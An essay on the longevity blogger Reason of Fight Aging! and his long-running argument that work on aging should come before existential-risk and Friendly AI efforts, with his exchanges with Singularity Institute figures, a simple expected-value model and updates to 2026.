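# Reason of Fight Aging! on existential risk, Friendly AI and whether aging should come first

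## Fight Aging! and the Singularity Institute

Fight Aging! is a blog about the biology of aging and the campaign to treat aging as a medical condition. Reason, as the blogger calls himself, has written it since 2004. Over the same years, another group of campaigners, close to Reason's own in membership and funding, has held that the risk of advanced artificial intelligence or some other catastrophe destroying humanity deserves attention first. Reason and his allies use the figure of about 100,000 deaths from aging a day, whereas an extinction would kill everyone. People who accept both statements still have to decide where the next dollar or year of work should go, and Reason has argued since at least 2005 that it should go to aging.

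Reason began in 2001 with the Longevity Meme, a news site with a weekly newsletter. Fight Aging! grew out of it three years later and replaced it in 2011. Reason is also co-founder and chief executive of Repair Biotechnologies, which works to reverse atherosclerosis (the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries), and he has invested in several other young firms in the field. In Fight Aging!'s *To Live is to Change*, a farewell to the older site, he said he had tired of only thinking about longevity science and, as a non-biologist, had taken up writing and advocacy. This background shows in his writing about the AI groups, much of which assesses them as fellow campaigners.

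Reason asks readers to fund Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), the research programme of the biomedical gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. Its premise is that damage builds up in cells and tissues over a lifetime and causes the diseases of old age. Doctors could then repair the damage periodically, before the diseases appear. A treatment that repairs some of this damage is called a rejuvenation therapy. In press coverage that Reason gathered in Fight Aging!'s *From Around the Web on Thiel's $3.5 Million Donation*, de Grey compared the body to vintage cars, which careful owners have kept running for 100 years although they were designed to last 15.

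De Grey thinks the first repairs can be incomplete. A partial repair gives a patient some extra years, during which researchers can work on the unsolved parts of the problem. If medicine improves fast enough, remaining life expectancy rises by at least a year every year, a rate that de Grey calls longevity escape velocity. In a talk at the 2006 Singularity Summit, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published as *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007), he gave even odds of reaching that rate within 25 or 30 years, provided that good funding came in the next ten, but added that with bad luck it could take 100 years.

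AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence as a nonprofit in July 2000. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The "singularity" in its original name is a future period in which technology changes so fast that nobody can foresee the result. In the same talk, de Grey, who advised the Institute, explained its worry that engineers might build a program that understands its own workings well enough to improve them. The improved program could make further improvements, and its abilities might soon far exceed any human's. Such a machine might not treat people as very important. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design features that a benevolent AI would need, and "Friendly AI" became the term for a very capable AI whose goals are good for people. According to de Grey,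 the hard part is keeping the machine friendly through every revision it makes to itself. He said that nobody knew whether this was possible, and that much of the Institute's work was philosophy, because its staff first had to define "friendly" precisely enough for a computer.

An AI that wiped out humanity is the standard example of an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the term as a risk that would either end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically damage its potential. Aging falls outside this definition, however many people it kills, because each generation replaces the last.

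### A shared circle

The two causes drew on the same people. Reason wrote in the October newsletter, Longevity Meme (2009), that AI advocates and longevity advocates went to the same conferences, approached the same funders and belonged to each other's organisations. De Grey, the clearest case, had worked in AI early in his career and advised the Institute on publicity, since he was used to dealing with the press about his own work. The main shared donor was Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. By April 2006 Thiel was an adviser and patron of the Institute, and that September he pledged $3.5 million to SENS research.

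Sharing donors also meant competing for donations. The same newsletter carried Reason's reply to a blogger who had compared longevity research with self-improving AI as uses for his money and put AI first. Reason argued that donating to longevity science does good even if the therapies come too late for the donor, because everyone else gets them sooner.

### Early doubts about the timetable

Reason and Yudkowsky had argued about the future before Fight Aging! existed. In July 2001, a poster called Reason asked a futurist mailing list for articles on life extension. The name, the project and the year all fit the founder of the Longevity Meme. A few days later, Reason wrote that he did not expect the singularity to come soon enough to save everyone from old age (quoted in Leitl, 2001).

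Yudkowsky had told the list that anyone under forty had a "cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age. Reason answered that such certainty was starting to look like faith in technology, pointed to the time that trial and error takes, and asked for arguments with numbers in them. Yudkowsky (2001), in the thread *life extension advocacy plans*, declined to give any because people can use loose numbers to prove whatever they like. He expected a singularity within the next decade, thought an unexpected delay might push it to 2020, and gave 2030 no real probability. His guarantee covered only old age, because he thought the same technologies might kill everyone. Both 2011 and 2020 passed without a singularity, so Reason had good grounds for distrusting Yudkowsky's confidence, though 2030 has still to come.

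Less than an hour after that message, Yudkowsky (2001) responded to another of Reason's remarks. Reason had called his own interest in life extension "cold and calculating risk analysis" and said that any risk of his ceasing to exist was unacceptable. Yudkowsky replied that all risk is undesirable but some is necessary, since people may have to run one risk to reduce a larger one. He presented this as a pedantic point, but the same reasoning was behind the Institute's plan to attempt something dangerous carefully before somebody else did it carelessly.

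By 2005 Reason had developed his doubt into an argument, prompted by *The Singularity Is Near*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast self-improving AI, the reverse engineering of the brain and radical life extension. In *Reading "The Singularity is Near"*, Reason (2005) accepted nearly all of the forecast. He thought these technologies, including self-improving AI, would arrive barring catastrophe, but he disputed the dates for two reasons.

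People had repeatedly underestimated how hard general AI would be, and Reason saw this as part of a wider tendency to underestimate the complexity of managing very many interacting parts. Nanotechnology enthusiasts of the 1990s had come to see that controlling millions of tiny robots would be harder than making them. Biologists face the same problem with cells. Reason argued that they make progress with gene and stem cell therapies because they adjust the settings of machinery that already manages its own complexity. Replacing that machinery, or copying a brain, would be a far larger step.

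The other reason was that people take about as long as they ever did to meet, raise funds and make decisions, so a cycle of research or business has a minimum length that faster computers do not shorten. Cheaper tools help by letting more teams try a problem at once, but each attempt still follows what Reason called "the old human timetable". He concluded that Kurzweil was too optimistic by at least a decade or two, and that the work on aging should therefore come first.

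Reason himself pointed out a gap in the argument. Both limits hold only while unaided humans do the thinking, and he wrote that they move once machines or enhanced people can handle complexity directly. So his case for a slow approach to AI depends on AI not arriving early by some other route. He also offered no measurements for the minimum length of a research cycle, only his experience of trying to make large organisations more efficient. His "a decade or two" is the kind of judgement he had wanted figures for in 2001. When he repeated the review in the Longevity Meme (2005) newsletter, he added a practical worry that too many capable people believed the medicine was coming along well without them, and that their absence slowed it down.

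### The Stanford Summit post of April 2006

Reason's fullest comment on the Institute came seven months later, in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a notice of the first Singularity Summit, whose subject was general AI. He told readers that general AI had little direct bearing on life extension in the near future, because medicine would advance in those years while AI was still in its earliest stages. In the middle and long term, he thought it would be highly relevant to everything people do. He argued that biotechnology was already limited by researchers' ability to understand huge datasets and complicated living systems, and that tools that eased this limit would speed up the whole field. The Kurzweil review makes the same argument.

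The rest of the post is about advocacy. Reason admired how the Institute had turned from one person's "force-of-will" venture into a professional organisation since Tyler Emerson became executive director. He saw Thiel's involvement as proof of this, and thought Thiel's name carried weight with other wealthy people because they trusted his sense of where technology was going. Reason advised anyone who wanted to get ahead in advocacy to watch how the Institute worked.

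Emerson wrote in with two corrections, which Reason added to the post. Reason had called the Institute the principal driving force behind the Summit, but Emerson pointed out that the event belonged to Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program and that the Institute was one of three co-sponsors. Emerson also did not want credit for Thiel's involvement, which came about partly because Thiel was impressed by the Institute's vision and objectives, "and especially by Yudkowsky's work".

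The correction about Thiel changes what other groups could learn from the Institute. A longevity group that took Reason's advice would have studied how the Institute was managed and how it dealt with donors. But if Emerson was right, the Institute had attracted its patron partly through its research, which no other group could copy by becoming better organised. Emerson did have an interest in saying so, since it reflected well on the Institute's work. Reason let the correction stand without comment and closed by comparing the Institute with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that had drawn interest and investment to nanotechnology. He wished for a few more organisations like that in his own field, to "complement and compete with the Methuselah Foundation", the charity then raising money for SENS.

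Reason did not say in the post whether Friendly AI could work or whether Yudkowsky's approach to it was sensible. His later notices of the Summits cover the Institute's advocacy but not its technical programme, and the disagreement of 2001 had been about dates. Although he praised the Institute, these writings therefore do not show whether he endorsed or rejected its research.

### The argument over hastening the singularity

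A reader, Kip Werking, made the sharpest criticism of the Institute on the page in the comments. The Summit's announcement had described the singularity as neither utopian nor dystopian. Werking thought it would almost certainly be one or the other, and that the Institute's members were far too confident of utopia. Michael Anissimov, who worked on the Institute's advocacy, was astonished. He wrote that everyone there was "horribly afraid" of disaster and spent much of their time arguing that a bad outcome was more likely.

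Werking then asked why they were working to hasten something they feared. He suggested one answer himself, that the sooner a careful group succeeds, the less chance a careless group has of succeeding first. But he thought nobody could tell whether hastening or postponing the event gave better odds.

Emerson replied that Werking had misunderstood the Institute's aim, which was to find out whether Friendly AI was a viable way to make the transition safe. He said the Institute would build one only if the research showed that it was. Werking then quoted several passages from the Institute's website, one of which described its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". None of them made the work conditional on anything. Emerson conceded that the passages had given a wrong impression and said that some of the site was four or five years out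 of date. He suggested reading "Friendly AI" wherever the text had "singularity", and admitted that he was not confident of either a good or a bad outcome. He argued that somebody would probably solve the engineering problem of self-improving AI some day, so it was better to have prepared.

Werking was right about the documents. As he pointed out, swapping the words does not add a condition to sentences that have none. Emerson was probably right about the intentions of 2006, since Yudkowsky came to disown most of what he had written up to 2001. De Grey put the Institute's case better than Emerson did. He doubted that the singularity would be good at all and thought that progress might be too fast. Speed mattered to him only for finishing Friendly AI before somebody else accidentally built an unfriendly one, and a person can want that without wanting the race to build AI to start early.

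This does not answer Werking's other question, why the Institute did not put its effort into delay, and Emerson never answered it. The Institute's order of work was also unclear to outsiders two years later. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) had to guess that the Institute would find a very robust solution to the problem of friendliness before building a powerful AI, and thought this order risky in practice.

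Werking himself thought neither course was worth his time. He argued that one person's effort matters as little as one vote in a presidential election. The comparison is weak because millions of people vote, while the website he had been quoting described those working on the problem as "a tiny handful". His argument would also count against donating to aging research, and he acknowledged that his distrust of activism set him apart from both Reason and Emerson.

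Reason took no side in the thread. He commented only once, to tell Emerson, who had repeatedly misspelled "explosion" as "explosition", that nobody could edit a comment after posting it. It was Werking who argued against hastening AI in these comments, and Reason later objected to putting AI first for different reasons.

### Publicity and money, 2006 to 2011

Five months after the Stanford post, Thiel, whose support for the Institute Reason had envied, was funding SENS too. The Longevity Meme (2006) newsletter reported that $500,000 of his $3.5 million would go to pilot research over three years. The other $3 million would match donations, adding $1 for every $2 that others gave to SENS research through the Methuselah Foundation before the end of 2009, so supporters had to raise $6 million to release all of it. Thiel told one blogger, whose report Reason reprinted, that investors and scientists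 were neglecting the root causes of aging in favour of profitable short-term work on its effects. Reason wrote that raising such a sum takes compelling science that can stand up to peer review, as well as a strong message and good organisers. This is closer to Emerson's explanation of how the Institute had won Thiel's support than to the one Reason had first given.

The Summit meanwhile became an annual event. *Reason* magazine (2007), which is unrelated to the blogger, reported that some 600 people attended the second, in San Francisco. By the summer of 2010 the Institute was well enough known that readers of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had asked several times whether it was a good place to give, according to GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010).

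Reason's opinion of the subject had hardly changed. In the Longevity Meme (2010) newsletter for July, he described strong AI, his usual term for AI at or above the human level, as "of only indirect interest to engineered longevity". Faster machines and better minds would speed up technology in general, but they were not direct contributions to longevity science. After the Summit he collected press reports in Fight Aging!'s *A Selection of Singularity Summit 2010 Coverage* (2010), including one on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was using AI to study the genomes of long-lived fruit flies. Reason wished that longevity conferences could generate as much discussion, and he credited the Summit's success to its organisers' years of groundwork and networking. He wrote that the longevity community was not yet good at this and should add it to its list of critical things to work on. One commenter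 called strong AI nice to have and SENS the better focus, and said that he was agreeing with Reason, although the post itself does not rank the two.

A later Fight Aging! post, *Peter Thiel on Longevity Research and the Defeat of Aging* (2015), makes it clearer why publicity mattered so much to him. He estimated that the first working rejuvenation treatments in old mice would cost 1 to 2 percent of the Apollo programme's budget. On that estimate, the science is cheap by the standards of great national projects, and the obstacle is that so few people want it done. He thought support from even a minority of the public would raise the money. A biologist who expected SENS to run into technical trouble would reject the estimate and have less reason to think that better advocacy could be enough to produce the treatments.

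The two causes shared a stage again at the end of 2010. Thiel invited a couple of hundred wealthy guests to an evening of "breakthrough philanthropy" in San Francisco, where eight organisations gave five-minute talks. They included the Singularity Institute and the SENS Foundation, by then the home of de Grey's research. Thiel's foundation offered to match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per organisation, which one reporter estimated could cost it $1.6 million if everyone gave in full. Reason's post, Fight Aging!'s *$500,000 for the SENS Foundation from the Breakthrough Philanthropy Meeting*, is mainly about that gift, which came from Jason Hope, an Arizona businessman. The post mentions the Singularity Institute only by name, in a quoted press report, and this time Reason did not hold it up as an example. He praised Thiel for giving the way a venture capitalist invests, backing many strange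 projects and expecting most to fail and one or two to change the world. He doubted that the evening itself had produced Hope's donation, and thought it more likely that long and invisible networking had.

When Reason closed the Longevity Meme in 2011, he concluded from these years that the site belonged to a time when advocates had to persuade people to take longevity science seriously. Advocates could now plausibly ask for large sums, and he had begun to think that asking was itself a form of advocacy, because a fundraiser who approaches a donor about laboratory work already under way also tells the donor that defeating aging is a real project.

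## The reply to the claim that existential risk matters more than aging

In September 2006, just before the news of Thiel's pledge to SENS, Reason quoted and briefly answered a blogger's argument in Fight Aging!'s *Reducing Future Existential Risks Versus First Things First*. The blogger had ended a post about the havoc people could cause with advanced nanotechnology by telling life extensionists that the greatest risk to living longer was not aging, "which we will eventually defeat cleanly", but existential risks such as superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and nanotechnology arms races. The blogger argued that readers could add more to their expected lifespan by making these disasters less likely than by any other means.

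He named only the blog, Accelerating Future, but it belonged to Michael Anissimov, who had defended the Singularity Institute in the comments that spring. Anissimov's essay for the nonprofit Lifeboat Foundation, *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*, used the same two sentences with "we" in place of "I". Reason's post is undated. In Fight Aging!'s archive for the month, whose top entry is *The Biochemistry of Being Fit* (2006), it comes after an item that *Longevity Meme Newsletter, September 18 2006* (Reason, 2006) dates to the 17th. It comes before the announcement of Thiel's pledge, which the Longevity Meme reported on the 25th as news of the past week.

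### Aging first

Reason called the passage "too damn optimistic" about aging. He wrote that even his younger readers would not live to escape age-related disability and death unless an all-out effort against the root causes began soon. Anissimov's "eventually" could mean a cure in 2040 or in 2140, but a reader who was 40 in 2006 could hope to benefit only from a cure in 2040.

Reason then argued that no such effort existed. In a passage that seems to come from one of his earlier posts, he said he would be optimistic too if aging had a research establishment as large and advanced as those for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. People could have started building one a generation earlier but had not, and he thought this generation might also fail to start.

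Finally, he expected a generation of life extension technology to be possible before the earliest commercial molecular manufacturing, meaning machines that build products molecule by molecule. He thought researchers would also need a generation of groundwork before they could use advanced nanotechnology in medicine. People would have "the luxury of focusing exclusively on the new existential risks of decades ahead" only when this was under way. Reason placed these risks later without denying that they were real, and the word "exclusively" allows for some people to work on them in the meantime.

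Two years earlier, Anissimov had argued in *Immortalist Utilitarianism* that life extension would follow by default once humanity was safe, because it had powerful economic and social forces behind it. Risk prevention had few such forces, he argued, since everybody expects somebody else to do it. Reason's second step answers this by noting that people have long wanted longer lives, and that desire had not produced the research. He gets some support from a survey that Fight Aging! covered the same month, in which three quarters of 1,003 Britons would not sacrifice money to reach 100. They may have pictured extra years of frailty, though, and might answer differently about extra years of health. Reason wagered that nine people out of ten would assume frailty if asked about living to 150.

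Reason was a better forecaster of nanotechnology than Anissimov, who expected people to know enough to build a desktop "nanofactory" by 2020 and possibly by 2010. Anissimov calculated that if each machine could copy itself in 15 hours, one machine would become 200 million in about 18 days. Nobody has built a nanofactory yet, which removes one of the dangers. It also removes one of Anissimov's reasons for expecting an early end to aging, because he hoped nanofactories would make people healthy and young within a few years of their arrival. Reason's pessimism about aging has also held up, since twenty years later no treatment makes anyone safe from dying of old age.

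### The second exchange, 2007

The following summer, Accelerating Future made a stronger form of the argument. It described curing aging and preventing extinction as two parts of living as long as possible, and complained that life extensionists cared almost entirely about curing aging. It said a cure would be "worse than useless" if humanity destroyed itself a few years later. Reversing Reason's order, it argued that people should overinvest in preventing catastrophe, offer cryonics (freezing the body in the hope of later revival) to those who would not live long enough, and return to aging once existential risk was under control.

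A longer version on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog (2007) attributed the neglect to psychology. Life extension is more pleasant to think about than extinction, and people find it easier to imagine growing old than dying with billions of others. A team that extends human life will also get credit for it, while no one clearly stands out for credit when many people each help a little to prevent a disaster.

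In Fight Aging!'s *The Lifeboat Viewpoint* (2007), Reason gave an answer that did not depend on dates. He wrote that history shows people paying attention to such threats and organising against them as they become apparent, and he counted the Lifeboat Foundation as part of that process. He therefore believed that existential risk would largely be dealt with anyway, as his opponent believed about aging. If anything, he thought people overreacted to perceived threats and let others exploit their poor understanding, while research on radical life extension was short of money.

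Reason named no historical cases. The usual examples are wars, epidemics and industrial accidents, which left survivors who could learn from them, but nobody can gain experience of extinction, as a contributor to the Lifeboat Foundation blog observed that month. The same contributor described readers' reactions when a *Houston Chronicle* blogger covered the subject. One reader suggested hiring the actor Will Smith to save the world, and another said he himself would be dead and would not care. Anonymous comments are poor evidence of public opinion, but these readers do not seem to have overreacted. The Lifeboat Foundation is also a problematic example for Reason to use, because it existed as a result of some people putting existential risk first. If they had all followed his advice, there would have been less of the organising he was relying on.

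### How the odds decide the question

A simple model, which neither man used, helps show where they disagree. Let *p* be the chance that rejuvenation therapies arrive in time for a particular person, and *s* the chance that no catastrophe kills that person first. Suppose the person gains 1,000 years if both conditions hold. If the two chances are independent, the expected gain is *p* × *s* × 1,000 years.

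| Chance of therapies in time (*p*) | Chance of no catastrophe (*s*) | Years added by one more percentage point of *p* | Years added by one more percentage point of *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 8 | 9.5 |

Someone who thinks the therapies will probably come too late should work on aging, because surviving a catastrophe is of little use to a person who then dies at 85. Someone who is nearly sure they will come in time should work on preventing the catastrophe. The two kinds of work are equally valuable when *p* equals *s*. The 1,000 years cancels out of the comparison, so a reader who finds that figure absurd can use 50 instead. Reason and Anissimov disagreed largely about *p*, so they could have agreed completely about the danger from AI and nanotechnology and still given opposite advice.

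Cryonics could in principle settle the question in Anissimov's favour, since a frozen patient can wait for an eventual cure for aging. But in a 2004 example, he put the chance of revival at 0.1 percent and the chance of a cure for aging after that at 10 percent. Together they give one chance in 10,000 of a lifespan he took to be 10,000 years, or about one expected year. He called these figures conservative, and someone with much more faith in cryonics would assign a higher *p* and have a better reason to agree with him.

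The model leaves out what each percentage point costs, which could easily matter more than the odds. At *p* = 0.1, aging research is the better choice only if a point of *p* costs less than eight times as much as a point of *s*. Neither man offered a real estimate, but Anissimov gave illustrative numbers. He supposed that $1 million would cover 2 percent of the needs of an institute for de Grey's research, so the institute would need $50 million in total. If it succeeded, he supposed, there might be a 25 percent chance that widely available therapies would follow. That comes to $2 million a percentage point, if nobody else would have paid for the work. He also supposed that $1 million might lower the chance of an existential disaster by 0.0001 percent, which works out to $10 billion a percentage point.

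The first figure was much too low. By 2006 de Grey was telling the *San Francisco Chronicle*, in a report that Fight Aging! reprinted, that he probably needed $1 billion over ten years. Even at that figure, a point of *p* would cost $40 million, 250 times cheaper than a point of *s*. These numbers are guesses and can't establish the real costs, but they are enough to see that Anissimov's appeal to his readers' own lifespans did not follow from his own example. In that essay, existential risk was the better cause because of the number of people who might live in the future.

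A catastrophe would also take the ordinary years a person would have lived anyway. For someone with 40 of those years left, and *p* at 0.1, counting them raises the value of a one-point increase in *s* from 1 year to 1.4, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

*p* and *s* are not really independent either. In another September 2006 post on Fight Aging!, Reason argued that short lives make people careless of the future, because "a future we will not live to experience has less value to us". If he was right, longer lives would make catastrophe less likely. He was commenting on an email from James Clements, who had pointed out that countries with young populations have more wars and crime. Clements also noted that these countries are poor, and poverty might explain both the violence and the low median age. A more modest link appears in *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause*, which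 has a section on preventing the aging of the people who study existential risk.

Other links run the opposite way. Anissimov listed expensive machinery as one of the few barriers that stop a terrorist from engineering a doomsday virus, so the cheaper laboratory tools that speed up medicine could raise *p* and lower *s*. A person who sees no other hope of escaping old age may also be more willing to gamble on a dangerous technology that might cure it.

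### People who do not exist yet

All of this and both of Reason's replies concern the lifespans of people now alive. That focus fit the passage he answered in 2006, in which Anissimov had addressed his readers' own expected future lives. But it leaves out what is probably the best argument for putting existential risk first, that extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Anissimov had made that argument in 2004, writing that if humanity spreads into space, quadrillions of people or more might live good lives, and that 0.0001 percent of a single quadrillion is a billion people.

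Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the best-known form of the argument. Bostrom calculated how many lives the stars within reach could support and concluded that every second of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of them. He still argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest total of well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of advancing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

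Bostrom also considered the view that what matters is how things go for people who exist now or will exist anyway, and that failing to create more people harms nobody. On this view, he thought, the importance of preventing extinction depends on whether anyone now alive has a real chance of an enormously long life. If nobody does, extinction would be a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease, and preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. He thought the chance was worth taking seriously, partly because medicine might learn to reverse aging within present lifetimes. If the chance is real, people now alive have far more to lose, and they need technology to arrive both safely and soon.

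Aging kills about 100,000 people a day, or 36.5 million a year. With some 8 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk corresponds to 80 million expected deaths, or a little over two years of deaths from aging. Someone who counts only people now living should therefore accept a delay of about two years in curing aging to remove one point of risk, while Bostrom's utilitarian would accept a delay of millions of years. Reason's order of priorities is defensible if only people now living count and money can bring the cure forward cheaply enough, but it looks indefensible on the utilitarian view.

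Not everyone who takes existential risk seriously accepts the second view. Holden Karnofsky, in *debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, wrote that he had very mixed feelings about treating a good life that would otherwise never have existed as equal to a premature death prevented. He was also less sure that people should work on these risks if the risks were very small. Someone with his doubts could give future people some weight, but less than Bostrom's arithmetic requires. But the possible number of future people is so large that even a heavy discount leaves extinction far worse than a delay in curing aging. Reason would have had to reject the comparison of numbers altogether, or argue that work on existential risk achieves almost nothing, to defend his ordering. He did neither in these two posts, which do not show what he thought about future generations.

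### If the danger is only years away

In 2006, Reason wrote that the new existential risks were decades away. Two decades have since passed, so an AI catastrophe in the next few years would not contradict him. But anyone who expects one can no longer rely on the last step of his argument, because the time in which he wanted people to deal with aging is nearly over.

In the model, a closer danger means a lower *s*, and this alone does not change the advice. A person who is likely to die of old age still has that problem in addition to the closer danger. With *p* at 0.1 and *s* down to 0.5, one more point of *p* still adds 5 years, while one more point of *s* adds 1.

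A catastrophe five years away changes the order in which the two kinds of work have to happen, because people have only those five years to prevent it. Research on aging takes decades to raise anyone's chances, and people can resume it after a pause, though more people would die because of the delay. Since the expected gain is the product of *p* and *s*, a pause is worthwhile if *s* rises by a larger factor than *p* falls. If five years of neglect cut *p* from 0.30 to 0.27, *s* would have to rise from 0.70 to about 0.78 to make up for it. A 20-year-old might lose very little by waiting, while an 80-year-old might lose nearly everything. For the younger readers whom Reason was warning, "first things first" could now mean AI. Reason also hoped that longer lives would make society more careful, but that effect would come decades too late.

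This still assumes that the extra work would make a difference. A contributor to the Lifeboat Foundation blog advised in August 2007 that people can safely ignore any risk whose probability they cannot change. On that advice, a biologist who knows how to repair aging cells but has nothing to offer on AI safety would do better to keep working on aging, even if they believe AI is the greater danger.

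## Whether to build AI first and let it cure aging

Anissimov wanted people to work on AI because it might kill them, but others in the same circle worked on it because it might cure aging. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, made their case in *AIs, Superflies, and the Path to Immortality* (2010). He accepted that a lack of money and the limits of laboratory technology held back research on aging, but he had become convinced that the human mind was the biggest limit.

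### Goertzel's long-lived flies

Since the 1970s the evolutionary geneticist Michael Rose had bred several lines of fruit flies for long life, and the longest-lived were approaching five times the normal lifespan. Goertzel's company Biomind used AI tools to compare gene activity in these flies with that in ordinary ones. It found changes in very many genes and biological networks, all adjusted to one another, rather than in a handful of genes whose effect a handful of drugs might have copied. Goertzel inferred that the networks behind a long life are the same ones that run the rest of the body. If so, people probably could not solve more than a moderate part of aging without understanding most of biology.

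He doubted that they could manage this unaided. Rose had pointed out to him that human brains prefer simple stories with few characters. Goertzel wanted to build an "Artificial Biologist" that would take in all the available data and see patterns in it as easily as a person recognises a voice. With its help, he thought, people would have practically complete knowledge of the human body in 30 to 50 years. When he asked some geneticists the same question over dinner in 2005, their answers ranged from 50 years to thousands.

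This also made Goertzel unsure about SENS. De Grey proposes to protect the DNA of mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, by moving it into the cell nucleus. Goertzel thought the idea was worth trying, but asked what would happen to the signals that depend on the DNA's usual location.

The flies are weaker evidence against SENS than they look. Many genes affect lifespan, so breeding for long life changes many of them and produces an animal that ages slowly. SENS aims to repair an animal that ages at the usual speed, just as a mechanic can replace rusty parts without knowing how to design a car that never rusts. Rose's own theory would be a stronger objection to SENS if it were true. Death rates stop rising in very old animals, which he took as a sign that accumulating damage is not the main cause of aging. But a group's death rate can also level off because its frailest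 members die first and the hardier ones remain.

### Reason's reply of August 2010

In Fight Aging!'s *Artificial Intelligence and Engineered Longevity*, Reason agreed that strong AI would make everything people had achieved so far "look small", but he did not think it was the faster way to end aging. He saw the therapies that SENS needs as "logical extensions of the biotechnology of today" and expected meaningful ones in 20 to 30 years with full funding. As in 2006, he blamed slow progress on the lack of a large, well-funded research community. He contrasted this with regenerative medicine, which did have support, and predicted that its doctors would be growing organs to order by the 2030s even if AI research made no progress.

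He thought strong AI was also a few decades away, if its own funding grew. In the best case, then, it would arrive at about the same time as the first rejuvenation therapies, and people who had waited for it would have gained nothing.

Goertzel had not told anyone to wait. In his article he asked whether biologists should retrain as AI programmers and answered "Of course not". He hoped that ordinary drug research would give him another 5 or 15 years, during which somebody might finish the job. The disagreement was therefore about where extra effort would do most good. Reason's argument on this is weak because his two dates coincide only if SENS gets full funding, which he said in the same post it did not have. Without that money the therapies would probably come after 2040, the AI might come first, and Goertzel's route could be quicker. Reason would still have a good case if an extra dollar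 brought the therapies forward by more than it brought AI forward. He seems to have believed it would, but he did not compare the two.

He also did not answer Goertzel's doubts about complexity. In 2006 Reason had written that researchers' limited ability to understand complicated living systems was holding biotechnology back. His 2010 claim that the tools were good enough is consistent with this only if repairing damage takes far less understanding than the rest of biology does, a premise Goertzel disputed.

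### De Grey's answer and the forecasts of 2011

The following June, in Fight Aging!'s *A Conversation with Aubrey de Grey on Aging and AI*, Reason quoted an interview in which Goertzel had asked de Grey about this idea. Goertzel asked whether an AI about as intelligent as a great human scientist, with every biological dataset in its working memory, could bring about the "Methuselarity" within 5 or 10 years. The term is de Grey's name for the moment when medicine reaches longevity escape velocity.

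De Grey thought this highly unlikely if the system only analysed existing knowledge, because it would need experiments to discover what nobody yet knew. His example was gene therapy on the cells of a living patient, which had to become much more effective and would take a lot of trial and error. He was still "all for" building such a system, saying that he might be wrong and that even a small gain in time would save many lives. At 100,000 deaths a day, gaining one month would save about three million lives.

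Reason was less enthusiastic, writing that AI researchers were "stretching the point" when they discussed how relevant their work was to rejuvenation. For the next two decades he expected little more than incremental advances in expert systems, which are programs that apply specialist knowledge to a narrow problem. He thought the first strong AI would most likely come from simulating a human brain, on computers that would only begin to appear around 2030. He argued that people heading into middle age in 2011 needed a funded research community and the scientific basis for repair within those twenty years, or the therapies would come too late for them. This was the same "first things first" argument he made about the dangers of AI, which he also considered distant.

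Ray Kurzweil was more hopeful about dates than either of them. In about April 2013, the Fight Aging! post *A Look at Some of Ray Kurzweil's Predictions on Longevity* discussed a newspaper interview in which he expected medicine to reach longevity escape velocity within 15 years. Reason thought, as he had in 2005, that Kurzweil was right about the direction but too early, and he now put the error at a few decades. He wrote that a first draft of the repair technologies could exist within two decades, but that the few scientists who wanted to build them would probably spend that time on groundwork, persuasion and fundraising. Hundreds of millions of dollars, he wrote, would let them "leap ahead twenty years". A few months later, one reader complained that Kurzweil had been saying "in 15 years" for more than five years.

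### The forecasts in December 2026

Reason was wrong about AI. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a type of neural network that learns which parts of its input are most relevant to one another. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model built on this design, in November 2022, just over halfway through Reason's two decades. Language models now do skilled work in programming, mathematics and science, far beyond an incremental advance in expert systems. AI has changed biology too. In October 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids.

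Reason seems to have assumed that engineers would need to copy the brain, the one general intelligence they knew of, so he based his date for strong AI on when computers would be powerful enough to simulate one. Training neural networks on enormous amounts of text turned out to be a shorter route, which required neither a simulated brain nor the computers of 2030. The looser estimate he gave in 2010, "a few decades", may still prove right for a system that can do everything a person can.

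His pessimism about medicine has held up better. Alex Zhavoronkov, the founder of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, told the *Wall Street Journal*'s Fabiana Negrin Ochoa in *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes* (2026) that nobody in 150 years has clinically proved that any drug extends life. He presumably means the lives of healthy people, since many drugs keep patients alive. Kurzweil's 15-year timeline ends in 2028.

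Some of the therapies have reached patients. In April 2026 an ophthalmologist in California injected a treatment called ER-100 into the eye of a man with advanced glaucoma, as Max describes in *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). ER-100 is a form of partial reprogramming, which exposes old cells to certain proteins long enough to restore a youthful pattern of gene activity, but not long enough to turn them into another type of cell. Plasma exchange, which replaces a patient's blood plasma, had looked compelling in animals, but one of the experts the Lifespan Research Institute asked about the year 2025 said published studies had largely failed to find convincing improvements in people.

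In Fight Aging!'s *A Look Back at 2025* (2025), Reason wrote that investment in biotechnology had been in a slump for almost three years, and that most companies working on aging could not afford a clinical trial however good their therapy was. Trials of drugs against senescent cells (damaged cells that stop dividing and cause inflammation) were still small, and one that reported results that year had 12 patients.

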